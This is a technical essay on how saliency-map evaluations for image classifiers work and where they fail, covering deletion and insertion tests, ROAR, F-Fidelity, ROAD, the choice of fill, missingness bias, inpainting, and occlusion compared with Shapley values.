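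Much of the conflict comes from how smooth the maps are. RISE and Grad-CAM highlight broad, connected regions, from which the network can recognise an object. Integrated Gradients highlights scattered pixels. Removing those pixels disrupts the image quickly, but adding them to a blank image doesn't produce anything recognisable.

Vandersmissen and Oramas tested how a map's texture affects these scores by blurring the Integrated Gradients maps. The average drop improved from 96.9% to 45.0% and the insertion area from 0.500 to 0.550, but the deletion area worsened from 0.059 to 0.134. Blurring a finished map adds no information about the network, so a good part of these scores reflects texture.

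They also calculated correlations between the tests across photographs, separately for each method. Insertion and deletion correlated at −0.64 to −0.72, which they interpret as a sign that the two tests imply opposite notions of a good explanation. These negative values are harder to interpret than the comparison between methods. They describe reversing one scale so that higher means better on both, but then explain the negative values as high insertion areas going with low deletion areas, which would mean the two tests agree. If they did reverse the scale, the result may mostly reflect the photographs, since a photograph that the network recognises confidently tends to have a large area under both curves.

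A newer comparison found less conflict. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) reports average results for 13 gradient-based methods and variants, each tested on all six combinations of three image collections and two networks. Across these 13, the rank correlation is 0.78 between deletion and insertion, and 0.79 between deletion and faithfulness correlation. None of the 13 produces the coarse blobs of Grad-CAM, so the maps probably differ less in smoothness, which may explain the better agreement.

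One of these tests, monotonicity correlation, ranked explanation methods differently from the others. It hides pixels in growing groups and checks whether the changes in the output follow the map's values. Its ranking has a correlation of only 0.08 with the deletion ranking. Multiplying each pixel by its gradient came first on this test and eighth on deletion.

The same method can still come first on several tests. Kavak and Wachinger's own method runs Integrated Gradients from 16 images of random noise instead of one black image and averages the results. It came first on deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation, and second on monotonicity correlation. But its faithfulness correlation was only 0.207, and no other method exceeded 0.08, so saliency values on these networks poorly predict how much the score falls when a random set of pixels is removed.

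The same study shows why a good deletion area means little by itself. Deconvolution, a close relative of Guided Backpropagation, had a deletion area of 0.158 on ResNet-50, which looks better than the 0.264 of ordinary Integrated Gradients across both networks. But its insertion area was only 0.117, and its maps for different classes were nearly identical. Removing the marked pixels destroyed the prediction, but removing many other scattered sets of pixels might have done the same.

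### How F-Fidelity tries to repair the removal test

Like ROAR, F-Fidelity, the method of Zheng and colleagues, trains on damaged images, but it avoids ROAR's leak of class information. The tester fine-tunes one copy of the network on images with up to a fraction $\beta$ of their pixels or patches removed at random. Because the removal is random, it reveals nothing about the class, and the same copy can test every explanation method.

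The second part of the remedy limits how much the test removes. Instead of hiding all $s$ highlighted pixels, it hides a random fraction of them, given by

$$\alpha^+ = \min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{\beta N}{s}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of pixels and $\alpha$ is the fraction the tester would otherwise choose. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, of which the map highlights 40, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Half of 40 would be 20 pixels, but the network practised with at most 10 missing, so $\alpha^+$ becomes 0.25 and the test removes 10. The result is the fall in accuracy, averaged over random choices. A matching test removes pixels that the map ranks low, which should do little harm.

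To find out whether the repair works, Zheng and colleagues needed maps whose order of quality they already knew. They made six versions of one method's maps by mixing in increasing amounts of noise, from none to 100%. A sound test should rank the six from cleanest to noisiest. The table shows the rank correlation between that order and the tests' rankings when the tests remove the highlighted pixels, with the signs set so that 1 is a perfect match. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs.

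| Images and starting maps | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best every time. ROAR's results with Grad-CAM are worrying, because it ranked noisier maps higher on both collections. But random partial removal without fine-tuning matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows. Most of the improvement on images seems to come from removing less, and fine-tuning made a visible difference only in the hardest case. Fine-tuning also helped on Boiler, a collection of sensor readings for detecting mechanical faults, where the corresponding test on low-ranked inputs scored 0.86 with fine-tuning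 and 0.53 without.

All four tests ranked the six versions perfectly on images when they removed the low-ranked pixels and kept the highlighted ones. They were less accurate when they removed the highlighted pixels, as in a deletion curve.

The validation shows that F-Fidelity can distinguish a map from a noisier copy of itself, but not that it can rank Grad-CAM against Integrated Gradients. Most people want such a test for that kind of ranking, which is also where smoothness causes problems. The validation also assumes that the starting maps are good. Grad-CAM's coarse maps may not be good on CIFAR-100's tiny images, which could partly explain the low scores in that row.

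Fine-tuning has its own drawback, because the tested network is no longer the one that produced the maps. Hesse and colleagues found that similar training reversed the ranking of Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. A tester can't easily tell whether such a reversal corrects an error or reflects a change in what the network relies on.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that their measure can estimate how many pixels matter. Suppose 10 of 100 pixels are important and the test removes half of the pixels a map highlights, up to five. If the map highlights 10 pixels, all five removed are important. If it highlights 20, only about half of the five are, so the damage is smaller. The measured damage peaks when the map highlights 10 pixels, the true number. The proof assumes that pixels fall into clear tiers of importance and that the map already ranks them correctly, so it can't help with a map whose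 faithfulness is in doubt.

### Maps trained on the test

A method can optimize directly for a small deletion area and a large insertion area, but ordinary gradient-based training won't work because both areas depend on sorting regions by value. Slightly raising a region's value doesn't change the order until it overtakes another region, so the gradient of either area is zero almost everywhere.

Schinagl and colleagues replace the sort with a smooth approximation in which a region can be partly inside the top $k$. They then train a second network, AHA, to produce maps that minimise the deletion area minus the insertion area. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs, and each map then took 0.016 seconds to produce. AHA can also be trained for a few extra steps on the photograph it is explaining.

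Møller and colleagues train an add-on called Ra-NEM, which uses the classifier's internal layers to produce a saliency map. Each training step draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the top $k$ pixels, and adjusts the map so that the classifier's original answer keeps a high probability.

Both methods do well on the tests they optimise:

| Method | Deletion area | Insertion area | Average drop | Seconds per map |
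|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% | 0.014 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% | 13.645 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% | 0.016 |
| AHA with three extra steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% | 0.547 |

These figures for the transformer come from Schinagl and colleagues. TIS makes its maps by removing random sets of patches, and MDA searches for the best patch order for each photograph separately. Ra-NEM's insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Ra-NEM ranked first on three classifiers but fifth on VGG-16, where it scored 0.139 below RISE.

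One can reasonably argue that these maps are more faithful. If a faithful map is one that predicts what happens when parts of the image are removed, then the best possible order for deletion and insertion is correct by definition, and it is reasonable to search for it. LIME does something similar when it fits its weights to the network's responses. Møller and colleagues prove that the order with the largest insertion area also gives the best set of features at every size, provided that each best set contains the smaller ones. They admit that this condition is unrealistic for many models. For example, if the best single patch is the cat's face but the best pair is the flank and the tail, no single ranking can be right at both sizes.

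The objection to training a method on these tests is that it can learn to exploit them. Photographs with pixels removed are unlike ordinary ones, so the method may learn which pixels disrupt the network's output when altered, whether or not the network relies on them in ordinary photographs. Vandersmissen and Oramas compare the pixels that do well on deletion to those that adversarial attacks alter to fool a classifier. To reduce this risk, Schinagl and colleagues rank blocks of pixels instead of single ones during training, vary the size and position of the blocks, and penalise isolated bright spots in the saliency map. They still call the areas under the two curves "proxy measures of explanation quality".

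Results on tests outside the training can help separate the two possibilities. MDA's results are a reason for caution, because its insertion area equals AHA's but its average drop, where smaller is better, is three times as large. AHA also came first on a version of deletion with a less revealing fill, scoring 0.160 against 0.169 for TIS and 0.189 for MDA. Ra-NEM changed ResNet-50's prediction by removing 16.8% of the image, while RISE needed 24.2%. But these last two tests are closely related to deletion, so success on them isn't independent evidence.

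Ra-NEM's maps also changed almost completely when Møller and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights, with a rank correlation of 0.051 between the old and new maps. This is less reassuring than it would be for Grad-CAM, because Ra-NEM is a trained network that takes input from the classifier's internal layers, and scrambling those layers would be expected to scramble its output.

A method trained on the test may improve for other reasons. Kavak and Wachinger discuss DiffIG, which steers its calculation with a predictor trained on the insertion area minus the deletion area. In DiffIG's own experiments, the method kept 96–99% of its best score with the steering turned off. The gains seem to have come from averaging over many paths, which doesn't require the test.

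The most informative check of AHA used a classifier with a known fault. Schinagl and colleagues added a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and fine-tuned the transformer, which then identified sunglasses with the circle 100% of the time. They had trained AHA on the original transformer, and its first maps for the altered classifier marked the usual features of sunglasses, not the circle. As AHA took up to five extra steps using the altered classifier's responses, the maps moved to the circle.

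In this case, optimising the test made the map more faithful in a way that doesn't depend on the test's score. AHA's first maps, made without the extra steps, are based only on the photograph and the name of the class, so they are predictions of what usually matters to the classifier AHA was trained on. Such predictions can have excellent average areas and still miss the one feature that determines how the classifier labels a particular photograph.

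## How much depends on what replaces a hidden region?

Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on photographs with parts filled in, so its maps depend on the fill. Occlusion maps, LIME, and deletion and insertion curves also depend on it. A convolutional network such as VGG-16 requires a value at every pixel, so a hidden region has to be filled with something. A grey square over the cat's face also makes the photograph out-of-distribution, so part of the 6-point fall in the "tiger cat" score may come from how unusual the picture is rather than from the loss of the face.

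The drop for patch $i$ is then a sum, $a_i = e_i + s_i$, where $e_i$ is the effect of losing the patch's evidence and $s_i$ is the effect of the fill. An occlusion test measures only the total. If the fill added 2 points to every patch's drop, the ranking of the patches would stay the same, but the ranking can change when the fill's effect varies between patches. A black square over a dark doorway changes almost nothing, while the same square on a white wall adds a shape with sharp edges. If the fill added 2 points to the wall's drop and nothing to the others, the wall in the six-patch example would move from fifth place to third, ahead of the cat's tail and paws.

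### When a classifier responds to the fill

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, named this problem missingness bias and measured it on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded what ResNet-50 predicted. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were black. When they hid half of each photograph at random, the model's predictions were concentrated in a few classes that reasonably describe a grid of black squares, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

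The order in which patches were removed made little difference. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, and once a quarter of the image was black, most of the new predictions were unrelated to the original object.

Jain and colleagues made LIME explanations with eight fill colours and compared the top patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours. On ResNet-50, the explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. The researchers also removed the top patches according to four explanations: LIME's for this network, LIME's for a ResNet-50 from another training run, LIME's for a vision transformer, and a random one. Removing the patches changed the network's answers at about the same rate in all four cases. A removal test can't rank explanations of this network if random patches do as well as LIME's.

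After training on photographs with half the patches blacked out, ResNet-50 responded most to the removal of its own LIME patches, as it should. This supports the view that unfamiliar fills had caused the failure. However, the retrained network isn't the one the user wanted to explain. Fine-tuning in F-Fidelity has the same drawback.

The bias has not gone away with newer designs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. Blacking out irrelevant parts changes the answer to "healthy", although the tumour is still in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class on altered scans, $q_c$, with how often it does so on the originals, $p_c$:

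$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

The result is zero if the frequencies stay the same. If a model goes from predicting "healthy" half the time to predicting it 90% of the time, the result is 0.37.

Their remedy, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and corrects its raw scores $z$ to $Wz + b$. Training picks the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$ so that the corrected scores on an altered scan give the same answer as the network's scores on the original. With two classes, there are only six numbers to learn. On the brain scans, the correction improved explanations from LIME and from SHAP, which also hides parts of the input. Explanations were judged by whether the top-ranked regions alone preserved the model's confidence.

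MCal takes little compute and works even when outsiders can access only a model's outputs. But it doesn't use the scan itself, so it can't distinguish a low tumour score caused by black patches from one caused by a tumour that really is hidden. It can only correct a general tilt towards some classes. If $W$ left the scores as they were and only $b$ changed them, the correction would add the same amount to the "tumour" score in every run of an occlusion test, and the ranking of the patches would not change.

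### Rankings that change with the fill

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, asked what the choice of fill does to comparisons between explanation methods. In their first experiment, they calculated deletion scores for over 15 methods on ResNet-50, using more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the calculation with different fills. The 11 fills in the full study fall into four groups:

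- **Noise:** random values from a uniform or a normal distribution.
- **One colour:** zero, a random colour, or the mean or median colour of the dataset.
- **Local:** the photograph's own average colour, or its pixels in a shuffled order.
- **Spectral:** a version of the photograph with part of its frequency pattern scrambled.

The deletion ranking changed a lot from one fill to another, so a researcher with a new method could pick a fill that puts the method near the top without appearing to do anything improper.

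Insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring. They report that 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score comes from fairly ordinary ones. They measured how unusual an image was by the distance between its features inside the network and those of the nearest training image. The 80% seems to be their chosen cut-off, since their plot marks the steps that supply 80% of the score and shows how unusual those images are, so it is safer to read the figure as "most of the score" than as an exact share.

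The difference makes sense because most of the area under a deletion curve accumulates early, while most of the photograph is intact. On an insertion curve, a few well-chosen regions can raise the probability while most of the picture is still fill. The best-scoring maps make the image recognisable in the fewest steps, whichever fill it started from. This would also explain why the broad, connected regions of RISE and Grad-CAM do well on insertion. A ranking that stays stable across fills may therefore reflect how well each method turns a strange image into one the network can recognise.

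On a vision transformer, with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was just as unreliable. Insertion depended on the fill somewhat more than it had on ResNet-50, so its stability varies by model.

### A linear model with two inputs

Picard and colleagues argue that the instability doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks, because it appears even in a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. Replacing input $i$ with zero lowers the score by $w_i x_i$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5, changes the score by $0.5\,w_i$ on average, whatever the value of $x_i$.

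Take two inputs and set $b$ to zero, so that the full score is 2.3:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 3 | 1 |
| Value | 0.1 | 2 |
| Average change with a zero fill | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Average change with added noise | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Setting an input to zero changes the output more for input 2, while adding noise changes it more for input 1. Occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input all rank the inputs of a linear model by $w_i x_i$, so they do better in a test that fills with zeros. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad rank the inputs by $w_i$, so they do better in a test that adds noise.

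The paper also states that ranking by weight gives the lowest deletion area under added noise, but this has the sign wrong. Noise with a positive average raises the score when the weights are positive, and a low area requires the score to stay low. Adding up the scores after each step, as the paper's definition does, gives $3.8 + 4.3 = 8.1$ if input 1 goes first and $2.8 + 4.3 = 7.1$ if input 2 does, so starting with the smaller weight gives the lower area. With a zero fill, the areas are 2.0 and 0.3, which also favours starting with input 2. In this example, the choice of fill changes which input has the larger effect on the score, but not the best deletion order.

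The general conclusion also holds with a simpler fill. If a constant $c$ replaces an input, the score falls by $w_i(x_i - c)$. With $c = -1$, the falls are 3.3 for input 1 and 3.0 for input 2, so input 1 should now go first, and the deletion areas give the same order (−5.0 against −4.7). Any constant below −0.85 puts input 1 first. Such values are realistic, because image networks often use rescaled pixels in which zero is an average colour and black is about −2.

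Also, the proof adds noise to the pixels, whereas the experiments replace pixels with noise. The linear result shows that the best method can depend on the fill, but it doesn't explain the rankings on ResNet-50.

### What should a fill do?

Picard and colleagues say a fill should remove the information in the region, which they measure by how far the network's raw scores shrink, while keeping the image close to the training images. None of the 11 fills did well on both criteria. Those that removed more information also produced images further from the training images.

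Ordinary fills are far from neutral. When Picard and colleagues gave the network an image made only of fill, it often assigned a class with high confidence. A grey rectangle that looks empty to people may still push the network toward a particular class.

They therefore propose a fill made for each network. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength $r$ and a phase $\varphi$ that sets its position. The method fixes the strengths at their average over the dataset and adjusts the phases to minimise

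$$\big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $f_\ell$ gives the activations just before the network's last layer. If they all reach zero, the scores come only from that layer's fixed constants, and the image carries no evidence for any class. The resulting textures differ greatly between networks, and they gave a better trade-off between the two properties than the other fills did.

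This is a sensible definition of "empty", but it applies to the whole image. A 35-pixel square cut from the texture and pasted over a cat's face has edges and surroundings that weren't part of the optimisation, so the network may well respond to it. Zero activations also may not be typical of training photographs. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation may miss the best solution. They also cannot independently check which methods should rank highest, so a better trade-off doesn't establish that the new fill gives more accurate rankings.

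### Four replacements on breast scans

Poolpol and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison of replacements. They tested seven saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches in steps of 5% and replaced them in four ways. The first two, "black" and "white", were values of −10 and 10 on a scale where the average is 0, both outside the range of the test scans. The third was the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excludes the patch from the transformer's calculation.

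The table gives the area under the deletion curve for a random order and for three of the class-specific methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the attention weights of successive layers.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
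| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, Grad-CAM beat the random order by only 0.008, and their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's lead was 0.176, about 22 times as large. Grad-CAM's own area was nearly the same with both methods, so the lead grew mainly because hiding regions in random order did much less damage without the black squares.

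With the black fill, all the areas under the curve are close to a third. A three-class classifier would average a third if it gave the same output for every scan, so the first few black patches may have destroyed the prediction regardless of where they were placed. An ordinary dark fill, the darkest value in the scan, did much less harm. It gave Grad-CAM a lead of 0.153, which is most of the lead it had with attention masking. The black result is therefore evidence against extreme fills more than against constant colours in general.

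Poolpol and colleagues also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout ranked first with black, Grad-CAM ranked first with white and with the darkest value, and the two tied with attention masking. These gaps are small compared with the confidence intervals, so they are weak evidence that the ranking really reverses. The evidence for a gap between informed and random orders is much stronger.

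The study covers one task and one transformer. Its classifier was 57% accurate and found only 53% of the malignant cases, and a stronger one might react differently to the same fills. Better separation from random also only partly supports attention masking, because a test can separate methods clearly and still rank them in the wrong order.

### Leaving patches out of a transformer

A transformer turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the patch's position. In each layer, every token collects information from the others through a weighted average. If $S$ is the set of visible patches, token $i$ receives

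$$o_i = \sum_{j \in S} \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{s_{ik}}}\; v_j$$

where $v_j$ is the information from patch $j$ and $s_{ij}$ is its relevance to patch $i$. The formula works for any number of patches. To hide one, the tester takes it out of $S$, and the remaining weights adjust to add up to one. If three patches had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first goes, the other two get 0.6 and 0.4. No colour has to stand in for the missing patch. The omission has to start in the first layer, or the other tokens will already have copied some of the patch's information.

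Convolutional networks can't leave out hidden patches, because their filters slide over a complete grid. Jain and colleagues tested the small vision transformer on the same ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified as crossword puzzles when parts were masked. The transformer's predictions stayed spread roughly evenly across classes. It often kept its original answer with large parts of the photograph missing, and when its answer changed, the new one tended to be related to the old one. Its own LIME explanation also did best on the removal test, and the random one did much worse. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows more photographs that transformers classify correctly with patches left out but ResNet-50 gets wrong with the same areas masked.

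Using a transformer doesn't by itself prevent missingness bias, though. The brain-scan model that Sridhar and colleagues studied was a transformer, and it showed this bias because they covered patches with black instead of leaving them out.

Images with patches left out also differ from the complete images a model is usually trained on. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) measured how much a transformer's probabilities changed as random patches were removed. Attention masking, which leaves the patches out of the model's computation, worked much better after fine-tuning on images with missing patches. Setting the patches to zero then worked about as well, which suggests that the fine-tuning matters more than how the patches are removed.

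Jain and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that retraining was unnecessary for transformers. The two results may be compatible, since they checked whether the top answer changed, and a model's probabilities can shift a lot without changing its top answer. An occlusion map records those shifts, so the stricter measure is the relevant one here.

The remaining tokens still carry their positions, so a transformer could in principle respond to the shape of the gap. The tester can hide only whole patches of the model's fixed grid. The method also can't be used on VGG-16 or the other convolutional networks used in most published comparisons of Grad-CAM.

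### Blurring and inpainting

A blurred patch has no sharp new edges and usually looks less unnatural than a black one, but it keeps the region's average colour and coarse shapes. An orange cat's flank is still orange after blurring, so if the network relies more on colour than on stripes, the score will hardly fall. A small drop could mean either that the flank is unimportant or that the blur left the important part in place.

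Inpainting replaces the region with content that fits its surroundings. *IBO* (2024) inpaints microscope images of tissue with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) reports that saliency maps of partly masked images tend to highlight the masked pixels, and that this doesn't happen when inpainting fills the same areas.

Some generators fill hidden regions better than others. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compared four generators for explaining a seal detector. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often gave unrealistic or incomplete results, and SDXL was inconsistent. The study chose Stable Diffusion after people inspected the images.

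However, whether an altered image looks natural to a person is a risky guide to how a network will handle it. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) tested two copies of ResNet-50 with different training. The copy trained on many artificially altered images confidently recognised objects in photographs with much of their area covered in plain patches, but the standard copy did not.

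They also tried filling gaps with pieces of other real photographs. Although these pieces are natural, confidence fell steeply, apparently because they contradicted the rest of the picture. Diffusion inpainting preserved confidence best. On a vision transformer, it had much the same effect as leaving the patches out, even on the model's internal activations. There was no obvious reason for such different procedures to agree, so this is good evidence that neither adds much strangeness of its own.

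Picard and colleagues object that inpainting can put the evidence back. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the test hides the snow, the generator paints more snow in its place, so the score doesn't fall even though the classifier depends entirely on snow. If the test hides the dog, the generator may paint snow there too, which adds evidence.

The mathematics makes the disagreement clearer. With a perfect generator, the average probability of class $c$ after inpainting is

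$$p(c \mid x_S) = \int p(c \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})\, p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\, dx_{\bar S}$$

where $x_S$ is the visible part of the photograph and $x_{\bar S}$ the hidden part. This is the best prediction from what remains in view. A drop therefore measures what the hidden region adds to the rest of the picture, and snow that the rest already implies adds nothing. Someone who wants to know which pixels the classifier relies on is asking a different question, and inpainting can give that person a badly misleading answer.

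Artificial images avoid the need to choose a replacement. In *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), a computer draws cartoon-like birds and can redraw the same bird without its beak or wings. However, the results apply to networks that classify cartoon birds.

### ROAD and the shape of the hidden area

In remove-and-retrain, the shape of the hidden area can reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. They trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using only the masks that mark which pixels a method would remove. With the masks from one method, the network was right almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a network given the complete photographs.

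Their test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses a fill that is hard to spot. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighted 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel gets 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves all their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the hidden area from its smoothness.

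Rong and colleagues checked whether removing the most important pixels first gave the same ranking of methods as removing the least important first. They also checked whether retraining changed the ranking.

| Rank correlation between | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| The two removal orders, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| The two removal orders, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
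| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Because retraining now made so little difference, ROAD leaves it out. Testing one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for remove-and-retrain.

Rong and colleagues think the leak caused much of the original disagreement. The second row of the table suggests it wasn't the only cause, because agreement improved just as much without retraining, when no network can learn what the masks' shapes mean. The new fill probably also helped by making the images less strange.

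ROAD is a clear improvement on filling with a fixed colour, but the eight methods in the comparison were all variants of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. The comparison therefore doesn't cover the difference between methods that highlight scattered pixels and those that highlight broad regions, on which other removal tests disagree. Averaging neighbours also works best for small gaps. In a large gap, it produces a smooth blend of the border colours, which has some of the same faults as blur.

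### Explanations with a fill of their own

Some explanation methods also use a fill. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the same pixel in a reference image, which is usually black. With a black reference, a black pixel gets no credit because the difference is zero, even if the pixel belongs to a black cat. Kavak and Wachinger replaced the black image with a single image of random noise, which improved the average deletion area from 0.264 to 0.127. Several newer methods use an image generator to bend the path between the reference and the photograph, but this gave no consistent benefit over a straight line.

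Their tests filled removed pixels with the average colour of the training images. The noise averages out to mid-grey, which is close to that colour, so the new reference may have had an advantage in this test. They used only this fill, as is still common, so the improvement might be larger or smaller with another.

Blücher and colleagues measured this kind of advantage for Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of hidden regions. Shapley values scored 0.47 when they used the same fill as the test and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. LRP, the best method that doesn't hide anything, scored 0.35. Matching the fill helped noticeably, but Shapley values outscored LRP even with the worst mismatch.

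### Combining the two removal orders

The scores in that comparison come from a measure that Blücher and colleagues designed to cancel the effect of the fill. To show how large that effect is, they first combined five fills, four patch counts and two versions of ResNet-50 into 40 versions of the removal test. They used each version to rank six explanation methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet photographs, and got 17 different rankings when they removed the most important patches first and 23 when they removed the least important first.

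To compare the 40 versions, they removed patches in random order and calculated the area under the confidence curve. A large area means the fill itself does little damage. The choice of fill changed this area far more (by 0.188) than the number of patches (0.074), the network (0.055) or the shape of the patches (0.037).

The random area also limits what each removal order can reveal. If a fill destroys the prediction at once, the random area is near zero, and no method can do much better by removing important patches first. If the fill does almost no harm, the random area is near one, and no method can do much better by removing unimportant patches first. Their solution, the symmetric relevance gain, is a subtraction:

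$$\text{SRG} = A_{\text{least first}} - A_{\text{most first}}$$

Each $A$ is the area under a confidence curve. With the same fill, this is essentially the insertion area minus the deletion area, which AHA learns to maximise. On the breast scans with attention masking, it is 0.301 for Grad-CAM and −0.007 for the random order, which should score zero.

The subtraction completely removes the fill's own effect if that effect depends only on how much of the photograph the fill covers, because both curves then lose the same area. It doesn't remove an effect that depends on which patches the fill covers. A black square, for example, is obvious on a white wall but invisible in a dark doorway.

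In the 40 tests, the new measure reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the tests also fell to 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate orders.

Picard and colleagues retested the combined measure with 12 explanation methods and 10 fills on a ResNet-50 and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest the results differ because Blücher and colleagues used only fills that remove relatively little information. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 40 tests by Blücher and colleagues included the pieces of other photographs that made confidence fall steeply.

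The number of methods also affects how much the rankings change. Seven methods can be ranked in 5,040 orders and 12 in about 479 million, so small differences between similar methods will produce more reshuffling in the larger test even if the measure is equally good. Picard and colleagues plot the changing ranks but don't separate swaps between near-equals from large reversals. Their result is enough to reject the claim that the subtraction removes the dependence on the fill, but it doesn't show how often a method with a clear lead under one fill would lose it under another, which someone choosing between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients would need to know.

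## What does hiding one region at a time miss?

An occlusion map could mislead even if the fill removed a region's evidence perfectly and had no other effect on the network, because each run hides only one region. If two regions carry the same evidence, hiding one may not change the output, since the network can still use the other.

### Two small functions

Two models each compute a score from two inputs. Both inputs equal 1, and hiding an input sets it to 0. The first model's score is the larger of the two inputs, and the second model's score is their product.

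| | Larger of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Drop when input 1 is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when input 2 is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the two drops | 0 | 2 |
| Drop when both are hidden | 1 | 1 |

In the first model, occlusion gives both inputs zero importance, although together they account for the whole score. In the second, it credits each input with the whole score, so the drops add up to twice the original score. A network might behave like the first model on a photograph of two tiger cats, if either cat is enough for a full score. A network that recognises a tiger cat only when both a cat's face and stripes are visible would behave like the second.

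Something close to the first case happens in real networks. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes photographs in which a small patch was enough for a confident classification, but removing that patch didn't lower the network's confidence. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) gives an example with several seals. A small region showing part of one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence in "seal", but preventing a confident classification required removing a much larger region, which contained nearly all the evidence for seals.

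### What Shapley values add

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both cases by averaging. Imagine starting with every region hidden and revealing them one at a time in a random order. Each region gets credit for the change in score when it appears, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With $n$ regions in a set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the value for region $i$ is

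$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

Two inputs can be revealed in only two orders. When the score is the larger input, the first input revealed raises it from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. When the score is the product, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. With either score, each input adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is 0.5. Shapley values always add up to the score of the full photograph minus the score with everything hidden.

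Occlusion measures the effect of region $i$ only when it is revealed last, with every other region already visible. The average over all orders also includes cases where the regions that could substitute for $i$ are still hidden, so redundant regions get some credit.

However, the two models get identical Shapley values even though they behave in opposite ways. The occlusion result measures the effect of removing input 1, which is 0 for one model and 1 for the other. The Shapley value of 0.5 is input 1's fair share of the total score, and it is wrong for both models as a measure of what would happen if input 1 disappeared.

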